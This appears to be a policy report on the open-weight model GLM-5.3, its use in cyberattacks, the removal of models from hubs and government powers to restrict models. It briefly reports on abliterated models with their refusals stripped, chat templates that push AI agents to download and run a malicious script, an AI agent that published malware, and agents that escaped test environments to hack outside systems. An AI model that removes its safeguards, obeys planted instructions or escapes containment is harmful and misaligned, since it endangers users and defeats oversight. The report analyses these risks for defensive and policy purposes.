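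Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued in early October that the alarm was proving wrong. GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold that people feared and its weights had been public for more than a month, yet there was little public evidence that much had changed. Lambert also claimed that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if the weights of Claude Mythos Preview had leaked in April. In his view, there would have been more attacks, but as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk.

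One quiet month is weak evidence for this. Attackers need time to learn a new tool, victims may not notice a break-in for weeks, and investigators usually cannot tell which model helped. Defenders' preparation also complicates the comparison with April. Fasano and colleagues write that the defenders in Project Glasswing found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before malicious actors had a comparable model. Glasswing began on 7 April, which gave its members a head start of about 20 weeks that a leak in April would have removed. If September was calm partly because defenders had used those weeks well, we can infer little from it about what would have happened without them.

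The name "Black October" caught on late that month, after a rush of announcements about critical vulnerabilities in widely used software, including one called PHP2Shell and another in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and manage code. On 29 October the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars.

Lambert reconsidered the argument on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026). Lambert largely stood by the earlier view, but admitted to being nervous about it and not being a security expert. Lambert now thought "fine" was the wrong word for what was coming, and described it as an expensive, forced change in how the industry works with software. Lambert also gave more credit to those in the AI safety community who had soberly predicted a new era of instability. But so far the trouble had been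 limited to companies running large digital products, and no public infrastructure had gone down. Lambert saw reports that emergency security teams were under strain as a sign that the system was working.

Lambert also pointed out that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The research group Epoch AI had used GLM-5.3 to build one for Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit a website that contained it. That takes effort, though criminals have long experience of doing it.

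Black October is hard to interpret as evidence for either side. A wave of announcements of vulnerabilities, rather than attacks, is what one would expect if defenders were using AI to find and fix old flaws, which is the purpose of OpenVuln and Project Glasswing. But attackers can also use each announcement to learn where to look, and users remain exposed until they install the fix. The wave can therefore make software more dangerous for some weeks but safer in the long run. Lambert links it to AI models in general, and the post's account of PHP2Shell, GitLab and Binance does not connect any of them to GLM-5.3.

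On 24 November, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the rise had begun in September, and attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to models. The NCSC said the attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent but not new in kind, and that good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

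In terms of the formula for counting incidents, the NCSC was describing a rise in the number of attempts, and perhaps of attackers, much more than in the chance of success against a well-maintained target. This is close to the acceleration Lambert had predicted. Organisations that maintain their systems poorly still face more risk, because more attempts make it more likely that an attacker will find them.

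On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October (Newsweek, *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks*, 2026). Attackers were trying to reach beyond the technology companies that Lambert had described as the ones affected. Targeting infrastructure does not by itself meet Lambert's test for something worse than a difficult transition, which was infrastructure being shut down.

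### How much of this belongs to GLM-5.3?

The evidence specific to GLM-5.3 comes from tests, which show that the model can build working exploits and sometimes complete an attack in a simulated network, and that its safeguards are weak. The evidence about real attacks concerns AI agents or open models as a group.

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having played a role, since Z.ai published the weights just before the rise that the NCSC dates to September. But attackers had other tools. Those who bought resold access may have been using a closed model, in which case removing every copy of GLM-5.3 would have made no difference. The notes to *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), a podcast from 25 October, link to two services selling access to open models without refusals, one of them a version of DeepSeek. The podcast also discusses Kimi K3.1 Pro, another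 powerful Chinese model, whose developer had promised to publish the weights by 4 November, so later attacks could have used a wider range of models.

In the weeks before Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI, Anthropic and independent researchers disclosed cases in which AI agents had escaped from test environments and hacked into outside systems without any criminal directing them. These incidents happened before anyone could download GLM-5.3, so its release did not cause them.

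Some attackers probably used GLM-5.3 in the autumn, given its low price, its abilities and how easy it was to find a version that refuses nothing. No one knows how many attacks happened that would not have happened without it. An estimate would need evidence from attackers' own computers or hosting providers' records, and would have to account for the other models those attackers could have used.

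### Who acted, and when

| Date in 2026 | Who | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 14 August | Z.ai | Announced the model with a warning, delayed the weights and gave security partners access |
| Around the end of August | Z.ai | Published the weights |
| 17 September | CAISI | Published an assessment of the model's hacking ability |
| 29 September | Anthropic | Published tests of its exploits and safeguards |
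| 29 October (news reports) | Irregular | Reported results from simulated attacks and advised users to test whether the model follows instructions |
| 30 October | Japan's AI Safety Institute | Published its own evaluation |
| 24 November | NCSC | Reported a rise in attacks using AI agents and recommended good security practice |
| 5 December | FBI | Warned of AI-enabled campaigns against critical infrastructure |

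## What can hubs and hosting providers remove, and does it reduce access?

In early October 2026, Hugging Face removed a derivative of GLM-5.3 whose name ended in "abliterated-for-offensive-cyber". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, found that the same uploader, Audnai, still had another abliterated GLM-5.3 on the site in November. The two models' names differ only in the words "for offensive cyber". A hub can delete a file from its own servers at once, but how much this reduces access depends on what remains available, including other copies and the means of making a new one.

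### From a warning label to a ban

The mildest measure a hub can take is to label a model. Hugging Face has a tag for models that are not suitable for every audience, which puts a warning in front of the page that users can dismiss with one click. A hub can also make a model harder to find. 404 Media's *Civitai Is Banning AI Generated Incest and Diapers* reports that Civitai did this in spring 2025 with content showing real people, and stopped creators from earning money on it. Fewer people come across such a model by chance, but anyone with a link can still download it.

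Access on request is stricter. On Hugging Face, an uploader can make users log in and accept conditions before they get the files, or can approve each person individually. Meta released LLaMA only to approved researchers in 2023, but its weights leaked about a week later. Audnai's remaining GLM-5.3 derivative also requires users to accept conditions, but these are unlikely to keep out anyone dangerous, because Audnai advertises that the model refuses only 7.5% of harmful requests.

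A hub can also block downloads but keep the model's page. Hugging Face did this in June 2022 with GPT-4chan, which the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained on posts from a 4chan board notorious for racism. Kilcher had also let bots running the model post thousands of messages there. Hugging Face first disabled the feature for trying the model on its page, then blocked downloads and posted a notice that it had done so. Copies survived elsewhere, and the instructions for Text Generation Web UI, a popular program for running models at home, later listed a torrent and a direct download as ways to get GPT-4chan. But unlike deleting the page, leaving a notice lets people who already use the model learn that something is wrong with it.

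A banned user can easily open a new account and upload again. In November 2026 the security company JFrog caught an AI agent using Hugging Face to publish fake models that stole passwords and keys. According to ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026), the account was back under a new name five hours later. Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories (the pages that hold a model's files) the same day.

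Banning an account should have more effect when its owner has uploaded many models. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) counted 34,439 models on Civitai that their creators had tagged "Celebrity", nearly all made to produce realistic images of identifiable people. One user had uploaded 975 of them. But almost half of the 2,804 uploaders had posted only one, so banning the most active accounts would have left many smaller uploaders in place.

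### Recognising a copy

After deleting a model, a hub can try to stop people from uploading it again. The simplest way is to compare the hashes, or digital fingerprints, of new uploads with those of the deleted files. The usual method, SHA-256, turns each file into a 256-bit number. Changing a single bit of the file changes about half the bits of its hash, so comparing hashes can identify exact copies but can't measure how similar two different files are.

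A program that compresses a model might round a weight of 0.1372 to 0.125, and round billions of others in the same way. This completely changes the file's hash, and so does fine-tuning, which shifts the weights slightly.

A model file's hash can change even if its weights do not. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) describes two models that an uploader called Mir2k published in November 2026 with a trojan, a hidden malicious program, at the end of each file. The files also contained a chat template, a small program that prepares each conversation for the model. Days after the upload, Mir2k replaced the templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that unpacked the trojan if the user ran it. The weights and the trojan stayed the same, but the hashes changed. A hub that blocked only the later hashes would have let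 through the earlier files, which also contained the trojan.

Hubs could calculate a hash from the weights alone, which would catch a copy with a changed template but not one that had been fine-tuned or compressed. To find those copies, hubs need a record of which model each one came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model, and honest uploaders usually do. A hub could also compare the weights directly, since a lightly fine-tuned copy stays much closer to its parent than to a separately trained model. A skilled uploader can defeat a simple comparison by reordering the model's internal units, which rearranges the weights without changing the model's outputs.

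Searching by lineage also returns too many models. A search for relatives of GLM-5.3 would include the official release, harmless compressed copies and any version that somebody had made safer. To pick out the abliterated ones, the hub would have to run each model and see what it refuses, which is expensive for large models.

Many image models pose a further problem because people share them as LoRAs (low-rank adaptations). A LoRA leaves the original weights *W* alone and stores two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product the software adds when it runs the model:

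*W′ = W + BA*

If *W* is a table of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, it contains 16.8 million numbers. A LoRA with *B* 16 columns wide and *A* 16 rows high contains only 131,072, less than 1% as many. The LoRA file includes none of the base model's weights, so a hub cannot match it to the base model by comparing weights. Hawkins and colleagues found that 80% of the celebrity models were LoRAs. Making one can take as few as 20 pictures of a person, about 15 minutes and a graphics card with 24 GB of memory, so a deleted one is easy to replace.

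### What stayed available

Runway, an AI company, published the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 in October 2022. Its training pictures came from LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion links to captioned images on the web. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported finding 3,226 entries that he suspected linked to child sexual abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed 1,008. LAION, the German non-profit behind the list, withdrew it and released a cleaned version in August 2024. This did not change models already trained on the old version. Thiel recommended that, where feasible, people stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 without added safety measures.

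Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page at the end of August 2024, eight months after Thiel's report, without explaining why. Software that fetched the model from that page stopped working until its developers pointed it elsewhere. An account unconnected to Runway put a mirror on Hugging Face. Around the turn of the year, Hawkins and colleagues still found more than 3 million downloads of the model a month there, which must have come from copies, even though a more heavily filtered successor, Stable Diffusion 2, had been available since 2022. The case only tests withdrawal by the developer, because Hugging Face could have removed the mirror and did not.

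Civitai removed far more after a May 2025 ban on models that imitate real people. It cited pressure from payment processors and new rules in the US and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. Laura Wagner and Eva Cetinic, University of Zurich researchers who had collected data from the site, found that it deleted at least 50,000 models. By July, more than 5,000 of these were on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

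Civitai announced the ban before it deleted anything, to give uploaders a short time to prepare. Users already organising an archive on Discord stepped up their work. They shared software that copied models in batches and re-uploaded them under names such as "Test model". A separate website let people look up a model's old name and find the new link.

About one in ten of the deleted models had reappeared on a single site within about two months. The share may have been higher, because 404 Media could count only the copies it traced. But anyone searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name would not have found the deleted models, so the ban probably reduced casual access. The notice period was fair to uploaders, but it also gave archivists time to copy the models.

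Hugging Face removed some of the copies only after journalists at Transformer sent it a list of links in July 2025. Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* reports that other copies stayed up and the most prolific uploaders kept their accounts.

Hugging Face prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but removing a model's safeguards does not by itself break that rule. In July 2026 the site had more than 6,500 models with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Stokel-Walker found another GLM-5.3 derivative there, described as "built for offensive cybersecurity", and its creators said they had tested it by having it write working ransomware. Hugging Face did not answer questions about why it had removed Audnai's model and not others. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi But Not of Biden* had described similar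 inconsistency years earlier.

An uploader can get around a rule about a model's stated purpose by rewriting the description. Similarly, Civitai's rules before the ban prohibited suggestive pictures of real people, but uploaders could comply by choosing modest example images for models that others would use to make explicit ones. An abliterated model is also easy to replace while the original is available, because free tools such as Heretic remove refusals with little work from the user, although running such a tool on GLM-5.3 takes powerful hardware.

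The malware case went better. Düzgün scanned all 3.27 million public model repositories on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and found five malicious ones. Two were Mir2k's, and the other three came from another uploader and had templates designed to make AI agents download and run a script. The five had 2,428 downloads by 27 November, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports 2,807 a day later. *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November.

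Cornelißen also found one of the five files on Ollama, another service for downloading models, where it had 173 downloads. Its SHA-256 hash matched the one Düzgün had published, so Ollama could have found it with a simple search. But there is no sign of an organised effort to save these models, which endanger their own users.

### Did fewer people get the models?

Hawkins and colleagues compared the two hubs at the end of 2024, before Civitai's ban. They looked at reasonably popular versions of two families of image generators, Stable Diffusion and Flux, and judged from each model's name and description whether it was meant to imitate a real person.

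| Models that imitate real people | Hugging Face | Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Among Stable Diffusion versions | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Among Flux versions | 186 of 1,286 (14.5%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Hugging Face's policy banned content published without the consent of the people it shows, while Civitai's did not explicitly ban models for making such content. This difference in policy could explain the gap, but Civitai also attracts a different audience, and the researchers counted only its LoRAs, the type of model people use most for deepfakes. Those two differences would produce some gap even if the rules had no effect. The 14.5% figure for Flux also suggests that Hugging Face was not enforcing its rule very actively.

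Comparing two categories of model on Civitai is more informative. The site had tens of thousands of models of adult celebrities, but it prohibited realistic depictions of children, and Hawkins and colleagues found no model made to produce them. Civitai reported that it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models optimised for child sexual abuse material, and that it removed five to ten models a month. Some uploaders may have hidden what their models were for, but the difference suggests that a hub can keep a category of model rare if it checks uploads instead of waiting for complaints.

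Neither Hawkins and colleagues nor the reports on Civitai and GLM-5.3 compare downloads before and after a removal. A good study would count downloads of a model and all its known copies for several months before and after the removal, and compare them with downloads of a similar model that stayed online. Without that comparison, researchers cannot tell whether people gave up, found a copy or switched to something equally good.

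Public download counts are a poor basis for such a study because they may be inflated. On 7 May 2026 Hugging Face removed a fake version of an OpenAI model that installed password-stealing software. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) put its downloads at more than 200,000. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026) gives about 244,000 in 18 hours, but adds that somebody probably inflated the number to make the model look trustworthy. Hubs have better information, such as how many separate accounts and internet addresses requested a file, and could publish totals without identifying anyone.

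### Hosting providers as a second point of control

A hosting provider has much of the same control as the developer of a closed model, because its customers never hold the weights. It can screen requests, check who its customers are, keep records for investigators and block users. If it stops offering a model, everyone who used it through that provider loses that access at once.

An attacker who cannot afford the hardware for a large model such as GLM-5.3 can rent processors, typically for a few dollars an hour each, and load the weights onto them. The company renting them out usually doesn't look at what its customers run. If a hosting provider refuses to offer the model, that stops people who need a ready-made service, but a competent attacker can work around it at modest cost.

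Some hubs are also hosting providers. In July 2026 the European watchdog AI Forensics found that seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face would undress a woman in an image on a plain request (Stan, 2026, *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*). The tools were Spaces, applications that Hugging Face runs on its own computers (Moon, 2026, *Hugging Face Reportedly Plagued With AI Models Generating Adult Deepfakes*). Hugging Face can switch off a Space for all its users, so removing a Space reduces access much more effectively than removing a file. The study suggests that the company had made little use of this power.

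Other providers sell access to models that a more cautious provider would screen out. In September 2026, a startup called Abliteration AI began offering an abliterated version of GLM-5.3, meaning one modified to remove its refusal behavior, through an API, which lets customers' software send requests to the model. *Startup Strips Refusal Behavior From AI Models and Profits From It* reports that the company does not offer the modified weights for download. It does not require a standard identity check and, for ordinary access, does not store prompts or answers. It does block requests involving self-harm or sexual content about children.

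Abliteration AI argues that identity checks are bad at telling legitimate customers from abusive ones. It also reports strong demand for testing whether attackers could trick the AI agents that banks and other large companies use. These are plausible reasons to want a model that rarely refuses. But if a customer uses it for a crime, the provider may have no record of the customer's requests to give investigators. Verifying customers would deter more criminals than a rule they only have to accept, and the provider could still keep the model available for security work.

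Hosting providers also depend on other companies, and any company in the chain can refuse to continue. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes how Civitai's image generator sent users' prompts to OctoML, which generated the images on Amazon's servers. Civitai and OctoML tightened their controls after 404 Media reported that OctoML executives had said some of the images "could be categorized as child pornography."

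Payment processors have had more influence than most outside groups over what hosts remove. Their pressure contributed to Civitai's ban, and 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reports that it also led a rival, Tensor.Art, to restrict models of celebrities. But Tensor.Art restricted pornographic content in general at the same time. A payment processor that wants to protect its reputation has little reason to separate harmful models carefully from lawful ones, and it cannot put pressure on people who give files away for free.

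### What a shared list would need

Websites already cooperate in this way to block images of child sexual abuse. Organisations such as the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children in the US and the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain keep lists of hashes of images that trained analysts have confirmed as abuse. Member companies compare uploads with the lists, so when one reports an image, the others can block it. Many use PhotoDNA, a method that Microsoft and the computer scientist Hany Farid developed in 2009. Unlike SHA-256, it gives similar images similar hashes, so it can recognise an image that has been resized.

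A shared list of SHA-256 hashes for weights would be easy to set up and would catch re-uploads of unaltered files. The Civitai archivists relied on unchanged hashes to let people look up models, and Wagner and Cetinic had a spreadsheet of the hashes of everything deleted. Hugging Face could have used such a list to find thousands of copies despite their misleading names. Catching altered copies would need an equivalent of PhotoDNA for weights. It would have to recognise a model that had been compressed or fine-tuned, but still tell an abliterated GLM-5.3 from an ordinary one.

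Agreeing on what belongs on the list would be harder. Possessing child abuse images is illegal in most countries and almost nobody has a legitimate reason to share them, whereas a model that can write exploits may be lawful and useful. Hubs also have different rules, and outsiders disagree about what those rules prohibit. Hawkins and colleagues thought that Hugging Face's policy prohibited models of real people made without their consent, while 404 Media found no explicit ban in it. A shared list would need an organisation that hubs trust to examine evidence, hear appeals and remove mistaken entries. Otherwise, one hub's error, or a government's pressure on one hub, could get a model removed from every major site.

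It is unclear whether any hubs have agreed to share hashes of dangerous weights. If Hugging Face and Ollama had such an agreement in November 2026, it did not promptly catch even an identical file. Civitai has committed to principles against child sexual abuse material drawn up by the non-profit Thorn, but these do not give other hubs a list of files to block. Malware would be a sensible place to start sharing hashes, because hubs already agree that it should be removed.

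Some sites would refuse to join. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers copies of Hugging Face models through file-sharing and lists more than 669,000 as eligible. It gives each file's original SHA-256 hash so that people can check their copy for tampering. The copies may not be permanent, because few people were sharing the popular models the site displayed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 765 GB model, had one person sharing it, and the others had nine at most. The torrents also draw on Hugging Face's own servers, so if Hugging Face deleted a large model, downloads would depend on a few volunteers with a lot of disk space, at least until more people joined in.

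### When removal is worth it

The argument for removal is that it stops people who would use a dangerous model only if it were easy to get. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could strip safeguards themselves, but that this is different from distributing the result to everyone. Civitai's experience supports this distinction, because its archivists saved thousands of models but had to hide them, and most casual users would not have known where to look.

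The case against removal is that careful, law-abiding users lose the most. *Be Ready Before the Attack* (Boudier, 2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an AI-driven break-in to its systems in July 2026. Its staff first tried leading closed models, but these did not work for an analysis that involved submitting large amounts of real attack data. Boudier, who works for Hugging Face, advises security teams to have an open model ready before they need it. The company has a commercial interest in open models, but this is a concrete case of defenders needing one. Researchers also need access to dangerous models to learn how they work and how to defend against them.

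Removal can also push honest users towards less trustworthy sources. Someone who can no longer get a model from a known developer may download a copy from a stranger, who could have tampered with it. All five of the malicious models that Düzgün found claimed to be uncensored or abliterated versions of other models.

These drawbacks are small for a model with one harmful purpose, such as making sexual images of a particular person, and hubs have good reason to delete such models quickly and look for copies. The drawbacks are much larger for a general model like GLM-5.3. Removing only its abliterated derivatives would probably achieve little, because the official version refused none of Irregular's attack scenarios, so many attackers would not need a derivative. To reduce access to the dangerous capability, hubs would also have to remove the official model, and hosting providers would have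 to stop selling it or check their customers. Security teams would then need another way to get it, such as a provider that verifies who they are.

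## What can governments order once the weights are public?

In most cases so far, hubs and hosting providers removed models by choice or because payment companies pressed them. A government can compel hubs and hosting providers to remove a model. It can also give orders to the developer, to businesses that use the model and to its own departments, but it cannot find everyone who has a private copy.

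| Who has to obey | Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | EU power to have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Law |
| Developer | Three US proposals for blocking dangerous models | Not law |
| Companies offering AI apps | EU ban on "nudification" apps | Law |
| Hubs | Chinese duty to remove malicious software | Law |
| Hubs and cloud companies | US ban on supplying models that fail a safety review | A commentator's proposal |
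| Business users | US ban on DeepSeek in defence contracts | Law |
| Business users | Wider US limits on Chinese models in federal contracts | Recommendation |
| Public buyers | US federal and state bans on DeepSeek | In force |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is unusual in providing for the recall of a model. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 93*, the European Commission may request that the provider of a general-purpose model (usually its developer) restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission can fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power became enforceable on 2 August 2026, 12 days before Z.ai announced GLM-5.3.

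The Act covers Z.ai even though the company is in Beijing, because it applies to anyone who supplies a model on the EU market. The definition in Springlex's *Article 93 Power to request measures*, an unofficial annotated copy, includes free supply if it is part of a commercial activity. Z.ai gives away weights but also sells access to its models, so it would struggle to argue that its releases are not commercial. Collecting a fine from a company in China is harder, so the Commission's leverage probably depends on how much Z.ai values its European customers.

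The Commission's case would be easier if GLM-5.3 counted as a model with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that line. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × active weights × tokens

Active weights are those the model uses for each token, a piece of text about the length of a short word. Z.ai reported that GLM-5, released in February 2026, has 40 billion active weights and was trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, which gives about 6.8 × 10²⁴ operations. GLM-5.3 would pass the EU threshold if its training took roughly one and a half times as many operations as GLM-5's. Below the threshold, the Act also excuses foreign developers of free, open models from appointing a representative in the EU, so the Commission might have nobody in Europe to deal with.

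A provider can try to recall weights that people have already downloaded, but it cannot ensure that every copy is deleted. The Act defines recall as a measure "aiming to achieve" the return of an AI system to its provider, or its removal from use. This definition covers AI systems, and Article 93 applies the same word to models. Z.ai could delete its own pages, ask hubs to delete the official files, end its service in Europe and write to the business customers it knows about. These steps would not disable copies on other people's computers, and Article 93 does not require those people to delete them.

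The procedure also takes time. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, may first hold talks with the developer. If the developer of a model with systemic risk offers adequate commitments, the Commission can make them binding and close the case. A recital in Springlex gives providers the procedural rights in EU product law, which normally include at least ten working days to respond, although the Commission can move faster in urgent cases. In those two weeks, people would download a model as popular as gpt-oss-120b about 1.4 million more times.

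An order to Z.ai would not bind the people who make derivatives. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its provider only after using more than a third of the original training compute, and abliteration needs far less. A hub is not the provider either. It has duties under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, and risks liability if it knowingly leaves illegal content up. But the Commission's concern about a model does not by itself make the model illegal content, so a hub could reasonably ask for a clearer legal basis before deleting every version of GLM-5.3.

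The EU's ban on nudification apps avoids some of these difficulties. It has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*, and also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The ban targets a use with almost no legitimate purpose, and regulators do not have to decide whether a general-purpose model is too dangerous. It should work best against hosted services, such as the undressing tools on Hugging Face, which Hugging Face can switch off for everyone. A file that adds this ability to an ordinary image generator on a home computer is much harder to police.

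### Powers the United States already has

The US government has moved quickly against closed models. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 were pulled in June at the government's request, shortly after launch. According to the Center for American Progress, a think tank, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Mythos on 12 June. Ten days earlier, an executive order had disclaimed any intention to require a licence for releasing models.

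Export controls are much less useful against published weights. The Commerce Department's rules generally exempt software that anyone can obtain freely. The department excluded files for 3D-printing guns from that exemption, and it could try to do the same for model weights, though it would probably face the same free-speech objections that Defense Distributed raised over gun files. Even then, a rule about exports from the United States would have little effect on weights that a Chinese company had published from China.

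Z.ai, under its older name Zhipu, is already on the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that American companies need a licence to supply. The listing makes it harder for Z.ai to buy American technology, but does not stop Americans from downloading its open models. Hugging Face used Z.ai's earlier open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate its July break-in.

The restrictions on DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, mostly apply to public bodies. Texas, New York and Virginia barred it from state government devices within about three weeks of the release of its R1 model in January 2025. The US Navy and NASA also told staff not to use it. These bans were largely a response to fears that DeepSeek's app would send users' data to China, which is not a problem when an American company runs the weights on its own servers. The defence policy act for fiscal year 2026 goes further, requiring the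 Defense Department to remove DeepSeek's models from its systems and forbidding contractors to use them for defence contracts, with waivers for purposes such as research.

Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, want to extend such limits to other Chinese models. Their report of 20 November (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026) followed a seven-month investigation that included document requests to Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. The companies used Chinese open-weight models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairmen recommend keeping such models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American alternatives. The Star's *Congress advances new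 bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes legislation, already before Congress, to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones.

The chairmen compare the models to equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about the equipment in 2012, but small phone companies kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen expect models to be harder to trace, since people can adapt and rename them and build them into other products. Companies therefore have a good reason to record which models they use. Replacing a model could still be cheaper than replacing phone masts, because much software can switch to another model with modest changes.

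Purchasing rules protect the buyer but have little effect on attackers. The chairmen themselves cite an attack in late September and early October, when somebody broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly with a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Barring DeepSeek from American government contracts would not have stopped that attacker. Such a rule can make a model less appealing commercially and protect a department from a hidden backdoor, but anyone who ignores it can still use the model.

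### Three proposals before Congress

None of the three main proposals on frontier AI (the most advanced models) was law in early December 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. Each would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| Proposal | Who would assess models | Power to stop a model | Main limitation |
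|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies | The Commerce Secretary could block release and issue emergency orders | Most measures would start after 18 months |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before release | Depends on the developer seeking approval |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations | The government could block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |

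All three deal mainly with the developer and the decision to release. They could prevent an American company from publishing dangerous weights, and might make it stop offering weights it had already published. None of them seems able to make other people delete their copies.

The July version of the FRONTIER Act shows how far an emergency order might extend. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Commerce Secretary could suspend a developer's training, deployment or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding. Violations would cost up to $10 million each per day. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment to include making a model available for others to copy or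 modify, which fits publishing weights. An order would also cover modified versions and others who took part in the suspended deployment. A hub that kept distributing the files might therefore have to stop, but a person running a private copy would not be deploying the model.

That version might not have covered GLM-5.3. It applied only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about 15 times the estimate for GLM-5. The regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it, so the emergency power would not have covered a dangerous model trained with less computation, however well it performed in hacking tests.

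The SAFE AI Act's sponsors also want emergency powers over models that pose "a serious and immediate danger", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The draft's liability rules could matter more for open models. They would hold developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties, and in principle this liability could continue after release. A developer that expected to pay for accidents would have reason to test more carefully before publishing. The rules do not obviously cover deliberate misuse, such as a criminal using the model to break into a bank.

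A separate bill, described in the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI* (2026), would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down. A developer that has published its weights could do this to its own service but not to copies held by others. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the frontier AI laws already passed in California, New York and Illinois concern transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. They do not solve the problem of withdrawing a model after release.

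### China

China has the most direct authority over Z.ai, but its published rules deal mainly with services and illegal content. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to companies that offer these services to the public in mainland China. If its model produces illegal content, Z.ai must correct the model and report the problem to the authorities. If it finds customers using the service to break the law, it must warn them, limit their access or cut them off, and keep records. A service that could influence public opinion also needs a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. Publishing weights for others to run does not clearly count as offering a service, so these duties do little to stop an attacker who already has the files.

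China's Cybersecurity Law bans supplying programs made specifically for attacking networks. A derivative advertised for offensive hacking might fall under this ban. The official GLM-5.3 probably would not, because it has many other uses. The law also requires services that distribute software to stop supplying malicious programs they know about, remove them and report them. This requirement could apply to a Chinese hub such as Alibaba's ModelScope. However, lawmakers wrote it with ordinary software in mind, and it is unclear when a model's weights would count as malicious.

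Rules from 2021 on software vulnerabilities limit what Z.ai can do with flaws it finds using its models. They restrict early publication and forbid sharing details of an undisclosed flaw with any foreign organisation except the product's maker. Z.ai can therefore tell an American software company about a flaw in that company's product, but cannot freely share the details with a foreign group of defenders.

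The Chinese government could probably persuade Z.ai to delete its official pages at home and abroad without relying on any of these rules. The House chairmen cite reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models. Such a restriction could keep a future model from spreading, but it would come too late to stop GLM-5.3 from spreading.

### The 2026 dispute over restricting open models

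In July 2026 Moonshot AI, another Beijing company, released Kimi K3, an open-weight model close to the best American ones. Reports followed that the Trump administration might ban American companies from using Chinese open models. The chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against restrictions. *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) recounts that OpenAI and Google signed the letter days after it came out, and Anthropic did not. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused the leading closed labs of wanting the government to "eliminate their open source competition". Companies on both sides had money at stake, since Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and closed labs lose customers to those models.

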